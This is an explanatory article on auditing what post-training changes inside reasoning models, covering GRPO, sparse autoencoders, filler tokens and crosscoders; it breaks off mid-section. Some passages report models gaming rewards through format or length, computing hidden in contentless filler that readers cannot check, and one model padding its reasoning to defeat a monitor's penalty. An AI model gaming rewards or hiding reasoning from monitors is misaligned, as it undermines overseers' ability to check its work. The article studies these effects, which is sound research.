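# Auditing what post-training changes inside reasoning models with sparse autoencoders and related tools

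## Post-training, features and filler tokens

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it teaches the model to follow instructions or to work through a problem at length before answering. A model that does the latter is a reasoning model, and the text it writes before the answer is its chain of thought. The base model is the model before whichever stage of post-training is under study.

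Developers mostly judge post-training by benchmark scores. A higher score means that a grader accepted more of the model's answers, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model to produce the improvement. Auditors try to find out by breaking the model's internal activity into nameable components, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and comparing those components before and after training. The improvement is harder to interpret when the model's responses also grow longer, because the added text might be either better reasoning or filler.

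### How a model becomes a reasoning model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses that developers have collected for a set of prompts. The training is much like pretraining, with a loss at every token of the response. The model learns any habits in the examples, so one trained on solutions full of second thoughts will also write second thoughts, whether or not they are useful.

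Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires a way to check the final answer to a problem, but not a worked solution. The model attempts the problem, and a program compares its answer with the correct one. In the simplest version, used in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, and the text before the answer is not rewarded separately.

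Many of these training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of responses to each problem, and response i, with reward r_i, gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on the size of each update and a penalty for moving far from a reference model. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the problem provides no signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that each response is judged only relative to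 the other responses to the same prompt.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so in a correct solution the algebra and a pointless "let me double-check that" are reinforced equally. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the tokens of each response, so a wrong answer of 1,400 tokens receives half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 700. This favors longer wrong answers, whether or not the extra tokens help.

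*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known run of this kind. The company trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no fine-tuning beforehand, and sampled 16 responses per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning inside designated tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew steadily longer during the run, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. The released R1 went through four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational reasoning examples, reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning. Differences between R1 and its base model therefore combine the effects of all four stages, and researchers cannot attribute a difference to reinforcement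 learning without the checkpoints in between.

### Why a score leaves the question open

The measured gain from RLVR can depend on how a benchmark extracts answers from a model's responses. Some extractors accept only answers inside a LaTeX box. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) gave 500 multiple-choice science questions to Qwen2.5-7B and to a publicly released version of it trained by RLVR on mathematics. The gain from training was 30.6 points with a box-only extractor, but 9.8 points on the same outputs when the extractor also accepted answers written as "the correct answer is B". The base model had written many correct answers outside the box, where the first extractor missed them.

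Across four such 7B pairs and three benchmarks outside mathematics, format accounted for 82% of the pooled gain. When independent language models read the answers in place of the second extractor, the share was 77%. Lyu generated new outputs and chose which extractors to apply, so the result does not transfer directly to published scores. On one 32B pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. The proportion varies with the model and the grader, and it cannot be determined from the score alone.

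Different rewards can also lead to nearly the same score. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially averaged 36.6 on three mathematics benchmarks. Rewarding correct answers raised the average to 53.0. Rewarding well-formed output without checking the answer raised it to 51.6, and rewarding format plus moderate length raised it to 56.8. The order of these results means little because one of the three benchmarks has only thirty problems. The gap was larger on a Llama-based 8B model, which rose from 18.7 to 38.7 with the correctness reward but only to 30.4 with the format reward.

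Even random rewards can raise a model's benchmark scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in RLVR, cites an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for true rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. There are three competing explanations. The first is that GRPO's cap on updates amplifies habits the model already had. The second is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The third attributes the gain to the model's strength. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy the model already had when prompted without a chat template.

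Scoring responses both with and without a format requirement helps separate changes in format from changes in correctness. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored every response from a small Qwen model twice. Strict accuracy required a correct answer in the wrapper the model was trained to use, while lenient accuracy required only a correct answer. After a short GRPO run, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the wrapper from 9.2% to 53.3%. Lenient accuracy moved from 27.5% to 30.8%, well within its margin of error. An auditor can't use these scores to distinguish recalled answers from derived ones, and so has reason to examine the network itself.

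### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. It keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The vector's value at a given layer is called an activation. The small Qwen model that Du and colleagues studied has 28 layers, and each activation is a list of 1,536 numbers.

Single entries in that list rarely mean anything to a human reader, because the network spreads each concept over many entries and uses each entry for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the TopK variety, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) brought to language models, it computes

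z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The encoder matrix W_enc produces one number for each dictionary entry, TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder W_dec turns the remaining values into x̂, an approximation of x. Each entry of z is a feature's strength at a given token, and a feature "fires" where its strength is above zero or above some small threshold. The feature's direction is the matching column of W_dec, which *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines as what the feature adds to the reconstruction per unit of strength. A crosscoder extends this design to two models at once, giving each feature a separate output direction for each model.

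Training the SAE reduces the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². This error can be the whole objective when TopK enforces sparsity directly, as in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026). *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) uses an older design without TopK, which instead adds a penalty on the total strength of the active features.

The reconstruction error never reaches zero. The SAE of Du and colleagues, with 12,288 features of which 32 fire at a time, leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 86 active on average, and explained 68.5% of the variance. The two results can't be ranked because the models, layers and texts differ. If post-training changed something in the unexplained part, an audit that inspects only features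 will miss it. Raising k, the number of features that fire at a time, shrinks the error. But as k approaches the width of the activation, the reconstruction becomes trivial, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out, and the SAE loses its main benefit, which is that each activation can be read as a small number of features.

Training gives features index numbers but no names. To label a feature, researchers look for what the passages where it fires most strongly have in common, and they may also check which next tokens it makes more likely. Galichin and colleagues first ranked features by how concentrated their activity was around ten words typical of reasoning traces. They then reviewed the top 200 by hand and kept 46 whose behaviour matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Finally, they varied each feature's strength during generation and had GPT-4o describe the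 effect. The manual review removed more than three quarters of the candidates, which suggests that the selection depends heavily on human judgement. A label that survives these checks is still a hypothesis. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) notes that a label taken from top passages may describe when a feature fires without describing what the feature causes.

### Steering and ablation

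To get at causes, researchers intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation:

x′ = x + α W_dec[:, f]

where W_dec[:, f] is the decoder column of feature f and α sets the dose. Du and colleagues add a whole set of such directions together. Galichin and colleagues scale the dose by the largest activation they had observed for the feature, in steps from minus four to plus four times that maximum, so that a negative dose pushes against the feature. Ablation goes the other way and removes what the feature contributed, strictly at the tokens where it fires:

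x′ = x − z_f W_dec[:, f]

If steering the base model with a feature reproduces an effect of training, the feature is sufficient for that effect at that steering strength. It is necessary if ablating it in the trained model removes the effect. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Any large enough change to a network's activations will also disturb its behavior, so both tests need a comparison with changes of the same size in random directions.

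*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) edits the chosen feature in the SAE's reconstruction, then adds back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that only that feature changes. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction alone would also discard everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. With half of the variance unexplained, that loss by itself might make the model perform worse. The ablation formula above also keeps the error term, because it subtracts from the original x.

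### What "strengthened" can mean

Suppose a feature fires on 10% of tokens at a strength of 2.0, so its mean over all tokens is 0.20, and after training the mean is 0.35. The feature may now fire on 17.5% of tokens at the old strength, or on the same 10% at a strength of 3.5. If the feature marks a return to an earlier step, the first change would suggest that the model goes back more often. The second would suggest that the network represents the same returns more strongly, perhaps with no visible effect on the text. Reporting the firing rate next to the mean separates the two cases, though the rate depends on the threshold for firing. *Features have life history. And we should care* sets it at one millionth, while Du and colleagues set it at 0.5 when they count strong firing over generated tokens.

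Length brings in a further ambiguity. The table continues the invented example.

| Trained model compared with base | Tokens on which the feature fires | Strength when firing | Mean per token | Response length | Sum over response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2.0 | 0.20 | 400 | 80 |
| Fires more often | 17.5% | 2.0 | 0.35 | 400 | 140 |
| Fires more strongly | 10% | 3.5 | 0.35 | 400 | 140 |
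| Only writes more | 10% | 2.0 | 0.20 | 700 | 140 |

In the last row, the feature itself has not changed. Its summed activation rose from 80 to 140 only because the response grew from 400 to 700 tokens, but the increase is the same as in the two rows where the feature did strengthen. If post-training only makes a model's responses longer, an auditor who ranks features by summed activation will wrongly conclude that it strengthened nearly all of them.

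*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared features between prompts of different lengths by summing their activations, then repeated the analysis with means because the lengths differed. The conclusions held. For reasoning models, switching from sums to means may change the conclusions, because responses can differ in length by far more than two versions of a prompt do.

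Dividing by length does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a trained model writes the same 400 tokens as before, with the feature at its old mean of 0.20, and then adds 300 tokens of rechecking with a mean of 0.55. The mean over all 700 tokens is 0.35. It has risen because the model does more rechecking, even though the feature behaves as before on comparable text. Running both models over the same fixed text removes this effect, but shows each model some text that it would not have written.

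Other measures also have weaknesses. A feature's maximum activation over a response ignores how often the feature fires, and a longer response gives it more chances to reach a high peak. The maximum is still useful with TopK SAEs, which set nearly every feature to zero at any given token, so averages can be close to zero and noisy. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) traced a disagreement between two of its metrics to this dilution, in one layer of one model, and used the maximum instead. Du and colleagues take their main measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and report drift as the change in a feature's mean activation there between checkpoints. Response length cannot affect this measure, but it also misses anything the feature does while the model writes its solution.

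No measure is best in general. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared several ways of summarising a whole conversational turn and found that per-token maxima were best for picking out the right turn from many, while features trained on turn averages described the turn most completely. When *Follow the Features* (2026) used features to select training data, reading the last token scored half a percentage point higher than averaging on the paper's combined score. In auditing, the measure has to suit the claim, and a claim about length needs a measure that length alone cannot change.

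A feature that looks like "careful reasoning" may instead track response length. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) sorted reasoning steps by whether they came from responses under 1,000 tokens or over 8,000, and found that the SAE directions most active on each group formed two separate clusters, most clearly in the middle and late layers. Long responses presumably answer harder problems, so the clusters could just as easily reflect difficulty.

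### Three kinds of filler

Writers on reasoning models use "filler" to mean at least three things, and they often switch between these meanings when arguing about whether longer responses are worthwhile.

Filler tokens are contentless strings, such as dots or counting numbers, placed between question and answer. A model computes at every position, whatever token sits there, and later positions can use the result. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small models could learn to exploit this, though the commercial models tested at the time gained nothing from dots. Some larger recent models do gain. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Because the filler has no content, a reader can't check this computation from the text.

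A hesitation marker is a word such as "wait" or "hmm" that often begins a further stretch of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that phrases like "wait" and "alternatively" in R1's output often signal that the model is reconsidering what it has already written. The marker states no step of the solution, and the same marker may come before a correction that fixes the answer or a repeated check of something that was already right.

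Padding is filler whose removal leaves accuracy unchanged on the tasks tested. Identifying it takes an experiment, whereas dots and hesitation markers are recognisable on the page. The categories therefore overlap. Dots can be padding on one task and working space on another, and a single response can contain both a "wait" that is padding and one that is not. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded a small vision-language model directly for longer responses. The responses grew while benchmark accuracy stayed roughly flat. The added text looks like padding, but flat accuracy during training shows only that the growth brought no net gain in accuracy. Confirming that the text is padding would require removing it and measuring accuracy again.

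### What it would take to call a length gain a shortcut

In the earlier example, the model's responses grew from 400 to 700 tokens while its score rose. Before calling the added length a shortcut, an auditor has to show that the extra 300 tokens don't help the model reach correct answers.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) offer one way to test that in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut the chain of thought off after its first k tokens, force an answer, and compare the probability of the model's final answer given the shortened chain with its probability given the full chain. Averaging the difference over every cutting point gives the Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. A value near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B by RLVR on 40 puzzle-like tasks, CIR fell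 on 19 of them, though accuracy could still improve. On tasks where the trained model's reasoning was unimportant, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

In the same experiments, growth in reasoning length went together with higher CIR, which suggests that longer chains do not contain proportionally less useful reasoning. CIR also depends directly on response length. If a model settles its answer after 300 tokens but continues to 900, its CIR will be roughly a third of what it would have been had it stopped at 300, although the useful part is identical. A fall in CIR can thus mean that the model relies on its reasoning less, or that it keeps writing after it has settled its answer.

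Deletion alone also can't show whether the model needed the extra tokens' words or only their positions, because it removes both. If accuracy falls after deletion, an auditor can replace the tokens with the same number of dots. If accuracy then recovers, the model needed only the positions. The extra tokens would be supporting hidden computation, so they wouldn't be padding, but no one could check that computation by reading them.

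Even if the tokens turn out to be padding, the claim that post-training strengthened an internal tendency to produce them needs separate evidence. The auditor needs to find a feature that rose on a measure that length cannot inflate, and show that ablating it shortens the responses without changing accuracy, while ablating random directions does not have this effect. The auditor still has to explain the higher score, since padding by definition does not produce right answers. The score may have risen because a reward or grader favoured length directly, because the model put more of its answers in the box, because it had memorised problems, or because it reasoned better in the original 400 tokens. In that last case, "shortcut" is the wrong word because the model has improved as well as become wordier.

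## What output studies show about longer responses and filler

Researchers have used accuracy, response length and word counts, none of which require looking inside a model, to work out why reasoning models write more and whether the extra text helps. An auditor can use their results to decide which internal changes to look for. If training lengthened only the answers to hard problems, the auditor would look for features that respond to difficulty. If it also lengthened answers that were already right, a general tendency to write more is the likelier target.

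### Why responses get longer

Responses to easy problems also grow longer during reinforcement learning, so rewards for doing the extra work that hard problems take can't fully explain the growth. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a model solved on every attempt before training. GRPO gets no signal from such problems, and the researchers left out the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, so these problems contributed nothing to the updates as long as the model kept solving them. Responses to them still grew longer, as did responses to held-out test problems, which never enter an update.

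The growth on easy problems must therefore come from what the model learns on other problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that hesitating and rechecking help on hard problems, and that the model picks up the habit for all problems because it uses the same weights for each. They counted words such as "however" and "wait" in responses to two groups of test problems: those the model always solved and those it solved less than 60% of the time. The counts rose in both groups as responses lengthened, and rose more on the hard problems. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because longer responses can contain more of any word. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model also lengthened responses to easy problems, perhaps simply because the model imitates long examples.

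Wu and colleagues then trained models to drop the surplus. When all 32 sampled responses to a problem are correct, their method cuts off any response at three standard deviations above the group's mean length. A response that loses its final answer this way no longer earns the reward. If one response in 32 fails, its advantage is about −5.6 while each of the others gets about +0.18, so even rare cuts can have a strong effect. The method altered only about 0.5% of responses. With it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept its accuracy on AIME 2024 (72.4% before, 73.2% after) while its average response fell from 10,299 tokens to 4,151. A version trained with a tighter length cap averaged 2,622 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 65.3%.

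So a retrained model could do without more than half of the original length, but not without everything the tighter cap removed. The experiment doesn't show which of the original tokens were padding, because training changed the weights as well as the text. Further training can also shorten responses without such cuts. Training the 7B model in the same family with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, shortened its responses from 13,088 tokens to 9,983 and raised its accuracy by 2.5 points.

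How an algorithm adds up its loss can also favour longer responses. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, whereas the token-level loss discussed here sums it. Under the sum, a correct response of 1,400 tokens is reinforced twice as much as one of 700 tokens with the same advantage, and a wrong response is likewise penalised in proportion to its length. In theory, then, this loss favours longer responses only where the correct attempts at a problem tend to be longer than the wrong ones.

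In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a token-level loss in the first stage of training a trillion-parameter model to counter pretrained models' tendency to write short responses. The chains of thought then became excessively long, with redundant steps and circular logic. The length also destabilised training, because small numerical differences between the software that generated the responses and the software that updated the model built up and threatened to make the run collapse.

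To recover, the team took the shortest correct response to each problem, had the model remove redundant text, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. They then resumed reinforcement learning with each response's contribution divided by its length, because they expected the token-level loss to make responses grow without bound. They also dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Because so much changed between the two stages, comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the loss alone.

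Responses can also lengthen when the loss is divided by length, as Wu and colleagues found with standard GRPO. These two causes of growth would probably look different inside the model. If hesitation spills over from hard problems, hesitation features should strengthen on held-out problems that the model could already solve. If the loss only gives long responses more weight, it reinforces whatever they contain, so there is less reason to expect one kind of feature to stand out.

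### Where "wait" comes from

The sudden rise of "wait" in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run made it seem that models first pick up the word during reinforcement learning, as they learn to reconsider. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited, Not Invented* by tracing the word through the training histories of open models. They measured its rate per 1,000 tokens in the outputs of 120 models and dozens of intermediate checkpoints, mostly on MATH-500, and treated the word as absent below 0.05.

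Their main evidence comes from 18 runs of zero RL, meaning reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model, as in R1-Zero. All 18 started from models that didn't use the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed absent or nearly absent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Part of that gain comes from the prompt template, because the base model scored badly with it. The exception was a 4B model built on Qwen3, which ended at 0.29 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, perhaps because Qwen3's pretraining data already contained reasoning traces. After seeing some of the results, the researchers decided to exclude released runs whose published accuracy they couldn't roughly reproduce. This rule makes little difference, since 22 of 23 runs fit the pattern without it.

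Models usually pick up the word from training data. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use the word, and 13 came to use it, at a median rate of 3.54. Most models don't have public pretraining checkpoints, but OLMo-3 does, and they show when it began using the word. The rate rose from 0.04 at the end of the first stage of pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage whose data included thinking traces.

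Once a model uses the word, the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it does so depends on the recipe. In OLMo-3's released zero-RL run, the rate rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. After 400 steps, it was 1.58 times the base model's rate. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base for the same number of steps with their own GRPO recipe, which had no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the rate fell to 0.81 times the base's. An auditor could correctly find that one of these runs strengthened a hesitation feature and the other weakened it, but neither finding would generalise to reinforcement learning as a whole.

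In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't use "wait", on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". They predicted that the word would spread during GRPO training, but over 400 steps its rate fell from 7.52 to zero occurrences in three million tokens. Meanwhile, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

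GRPO might have removed "wait" only as a by-product of making responses short enough to finish, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and added a matched version in which the planted opener was "Next,". In the "Wait," version, the word again nearly disappeared and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. In the "Next," version, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.6%, and the final model never wrote "wait" in more than eight million tokens.

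The two versions ended 1.6 points apart, which is too little to interpret with one training run each. A gain of about 25 points is possible without "wait", but neither final model uses the word, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a model that relied on it stopped using it. Kou and colleagues conclude that their recipe penalised the marker itself as well as long responses. Under the shorter limit, though, training also removed about 88% of the planted "Next,", so some of the marker's decline is probably GRPO undoing a style the model had learned only weakly from 512 examples.

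Where the word "wait" survives, it does carry information. The researchers gave OLMo-3 models partial solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error added, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The base model wrote it after 47.1% of the partial solutions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. The final zero-RL model wrote it after 73.7% and 25.4%. The gap widened from about 27 points to 48, so "wait" became a better sign of an error, although it also appeared more often after correct partial solutions.

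Counting the word is easier than counting actual revisions. Kou and colleagues had two language models label which sentences revised an earlier step, then compared those labels with ones agreed by a panel of human annotators. By the human labels, the share of revising sentences rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during the zero-RL run. By one model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9% on the same sentences, mainly because that model labeled too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. The audit covered only 60 sentences, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The disagreement still matters for work on features, because researchers often rely on a language model to describe what a feature does. The judge's errors alone could lead an auditor to mistake a rise in "self-correction" for a fall, or the reverse.

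### When contentless text raises accuracy

Filler such as a "wait" that leads nowhere, or especially a row of dots, looks like waste, and early experiments supported that view. According to Brauer and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought of commercial models with dots in 2023 and found no benefit. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues found that special pause tokens helped on a range of benchmarks if models had seen them throughout pretraining, but gave mixed results if models first encountered them in fine-tuning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, also from 2024, small models learned to use dots only when trained with examples that broke the task into steps they could carry out in parallel.

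Larger models gave different results. Greenblatt reported in 2025 and 2026 that recent commercial models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. In one of his tests, adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared thirteen large models on short arithmetic tasks. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to answer without a chain of thought. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between each question and its answer. The sequence was the same for every question, so it could not provide information about any particular one. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

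| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, no filler | With filler | 4-digit multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

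Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. However, its interface doesn't let researchers insert filler into the model's turn, and selection effects may have distorted the comparison.

The kind of filler matters too. Filler made of counting tokens had no effect on Qwen3-235B in this comparison, but some of the other 16 types that Baherwani and colleagues tried improved its multiplication. The types that helped most when the prompt contained five or ten solved examples also hurt most when it contained none. An auditor who tests one filler in one prompt format could easily conclude, wrongly, that a model can't use filler.

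A gain from filler also doesn't prove that the model used the extra positions to work on the question. In one test on Qwen3-235B, with no solved examples in the prompt, filler still improved multiplication when the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to earlier tokens. The gain can't have come from computation about the particular question at those positions. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention.

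They also tried to strengthen the effect through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-235B was given solved examples with randomly chosen types of filler, then wrote its own filler before answering. Training assigned advantages only to the answer tokens, and the reward did not score the filler. On multiplication, the model's filler still converged within about 30 steps on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. Training improved pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, but hardly moved pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Even pass@8 was only about one point higher with filler than without it, and no benefit from filler persisted at test time.

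Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model consider several candidate answers internally, but their evidence shows only that the eight attempts became more varied. For an auditor, the more useful result is that training gave the model a strong preference for particular contentless text with almost no gain in accuracy. A feature that fires on fruit names could have become much more active during this run, and if a benchmark score had risen at the same time, the feature would have looked important.

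### What the model computes at the dots

Experiments by Brauer and colleagues give a better idea of when filler provides real working space. They used tasks with a known intermediate value, such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, which requires the model to recall both numbers first. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, got 27.3% of these right without filler and 35.6% with 50 counting tokens. DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to about 72% with filler on an easier version with one number to recall.

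Several details suggest that the model was working on the question during the filler. The gain grew with the amount of filler, then levelled off. Filler before the question gave no gain, which makes sense if the model has to read the question before it can start. Scrambled numbers and letters did worse than ordered ones, by about ten points on the one-number task, so the filler has to be a sequence that doesn't disrupt the model.

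Unlike those two models, Kimi K2.5 had reinforcement learning for long reasoning. Filler also raised its accuracy on the two-number task, from 39% to 48%, when its normal reasoning was switched off. When told not to reason in words and shown some examples, it wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. A reasoning model can therefore improve its accuracy by producing text that states no step of the solution.

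Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions with the logit lens, which passes an activation from the middle of the network through the model's final output layer to show which tokens it favours. On the two-number task, the first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

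They then tested whether the answer depended on this content. They ran the model on two questions that differed in the recalled fact and copied the stored results at the filler positions from the first run into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the candidates for the second, and the model output it in 13% of cases. On the two-number task, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying every filler position, while copying the other 41 had very little effect. So in these tasks, specific dots hold specific numbers, and the model uses them. This doesn't contradict the attention experiment of Baherwani and colleagues, which used a different model, task and prompt, since filler seems to help in more than one way.

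The researchers also built a method for reading the hidden values without knowing the right answer. It collects the logit lens readings across all filler positions and the second half of the layers, subtracts what is common to all questions, and ranks the remaining tokens. The intermediate values were among the top two candidates in 35% to 85% of correctly answered examples, depending on the model and task. When a language model interpreted the top 50 tokens, the range rose to 82% to 94%, partly because of context such as the names of elements in the list. The language model added almost nothing on the systems of equations, where the nonsense variable names gave no such hints.

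The method works for values that correspond to a word or number in the vocabulary, and the tasks were chosen to have such values. It might miss other kinds of intermediate results. Sparse autoencoders don't have that restriction, but labelling their features would be harder than usual here. If a feature for the number 77 fires on a dot, the surrounding text may give no clue to what the feature represents, and someone could easily label it "punctuation".

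### Tests that separate padding from useful filler

Thus neither text without content nor a familiar phrase such as "let me double-check" is proof of a shortcut. The simplest test is to remove the text and see whether accuracy falls, and Baherwani and colleagues got a clear result this way. They gave Qwen3-235B two grade-school mathematics questions at a time, rewarded a correct answer to the second, and deducted more points the larger the share of its reasoning about that question. They had hoped that the model would hide some of its work on the second question in its reasoning about the first. When they added a monitor, the model instead wrote at great length about the first question, which made the share smaller. Deleting all of that text didn't lower accuracy on the second question. For that question the text was padding, and the reward explains why the model produced it.

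A drop in accuracy after text is removed doesn't necessarily show that the model used what the text said. In a related experiment, a monitor penalised any mention of the second question in the reasoning about the first, and the model produced filler text instead. Accuracy on the second question was 96.5% with the filler and 94.4% without it, but replacing the filler with a single random token restored the full accuracy. The model needed something in that position as a cue, whatever the words were.

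It therefore helps to vary both the number and the type of replacement tokens. If one token does as well as a hundred, the original text served as a cue. If accuracy rises with the number of tokens, as it did in the experiments of Brauer and colleagues, the model is more likely to be using the extra positions for computation. The type matters because some replacements disrupt the answer format. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler but almost none after lists of animals or fruits, because it abandoned the short answer format and started writing long outputs. An auditor who used only those lists as replacements would have concluded that the original words were necessary.

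Studies that remove single words have a similar problem. Kou and colleagues note that one team found that suppressing hesitation words hurts accuracy, while another found that it lowers accuracy only a little in models trained by reinforcement learning. A model that can't write "wait" may write "however" and still reconsider. If so, the test measures how easily the model finds a substitute and gives little evidence about whether reconsidering helps.

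An auditor can test whether longer responses help without editing the text, by giving the model different token limits and comparing its accuracy. Kou and colleagues did this with the model they had fine-tuned on "Wait," solutions, before any reinforcement learning. Raising the limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens increased the average response from 2,416 tokens to 3,954, but accuracy barely changed, going from 45.4% to 45.2%. About 15% of responses were stuck in loops under either limit.

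Averages can hide changes in both directions, so it is better to compare results problem by problem. On the two-number task, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by only about three points, yet Brauer and colleagues found that it turned about 9% of all answers from wrong to right, so other answers must have gone from right to wrong.

An auditor also has to run the same tests on the model before and after post-training, because the base model may already have written much of the same padding. Only the padding that training added could come from a feature that training strengthened.

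## Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

To tell whether post-training strengthened a feature, an auditor has to find the same feature in both models. This is hard when each model has its own SAE, because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so features with the same index are usually unrelated. The two SAEs may also split up the same concepts differently. Running a single SAE on both models avoids these problems, but an SAE trained on the base model may have no feature for something that only the post-trained model represents.

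Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learn one dictionary of features from both models. Researchers have used crosscoders to argue that supervised fine-tuning creates many new features while reinforcement learning creates few, and that a few dozen features explain why a model trained on mathematics also improves at other subjects. Both arguments depend on reliably identifying which features are new or stronger.

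### How a crosscoder works

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes one activation from each model, a_base and a_post, usually from a middle layer. Its encoder multiplies each activation by a separate matrix and adds the results:

f = ReLU(W_enc,base a_base + W_enc,post a_post + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output f contains one strength per feature, and both models share it. Two decoders then use f to approximate the two activations:

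â_base = W_dec,base f + b_dec,base

â_post = W_dec,post f + b_dec,post

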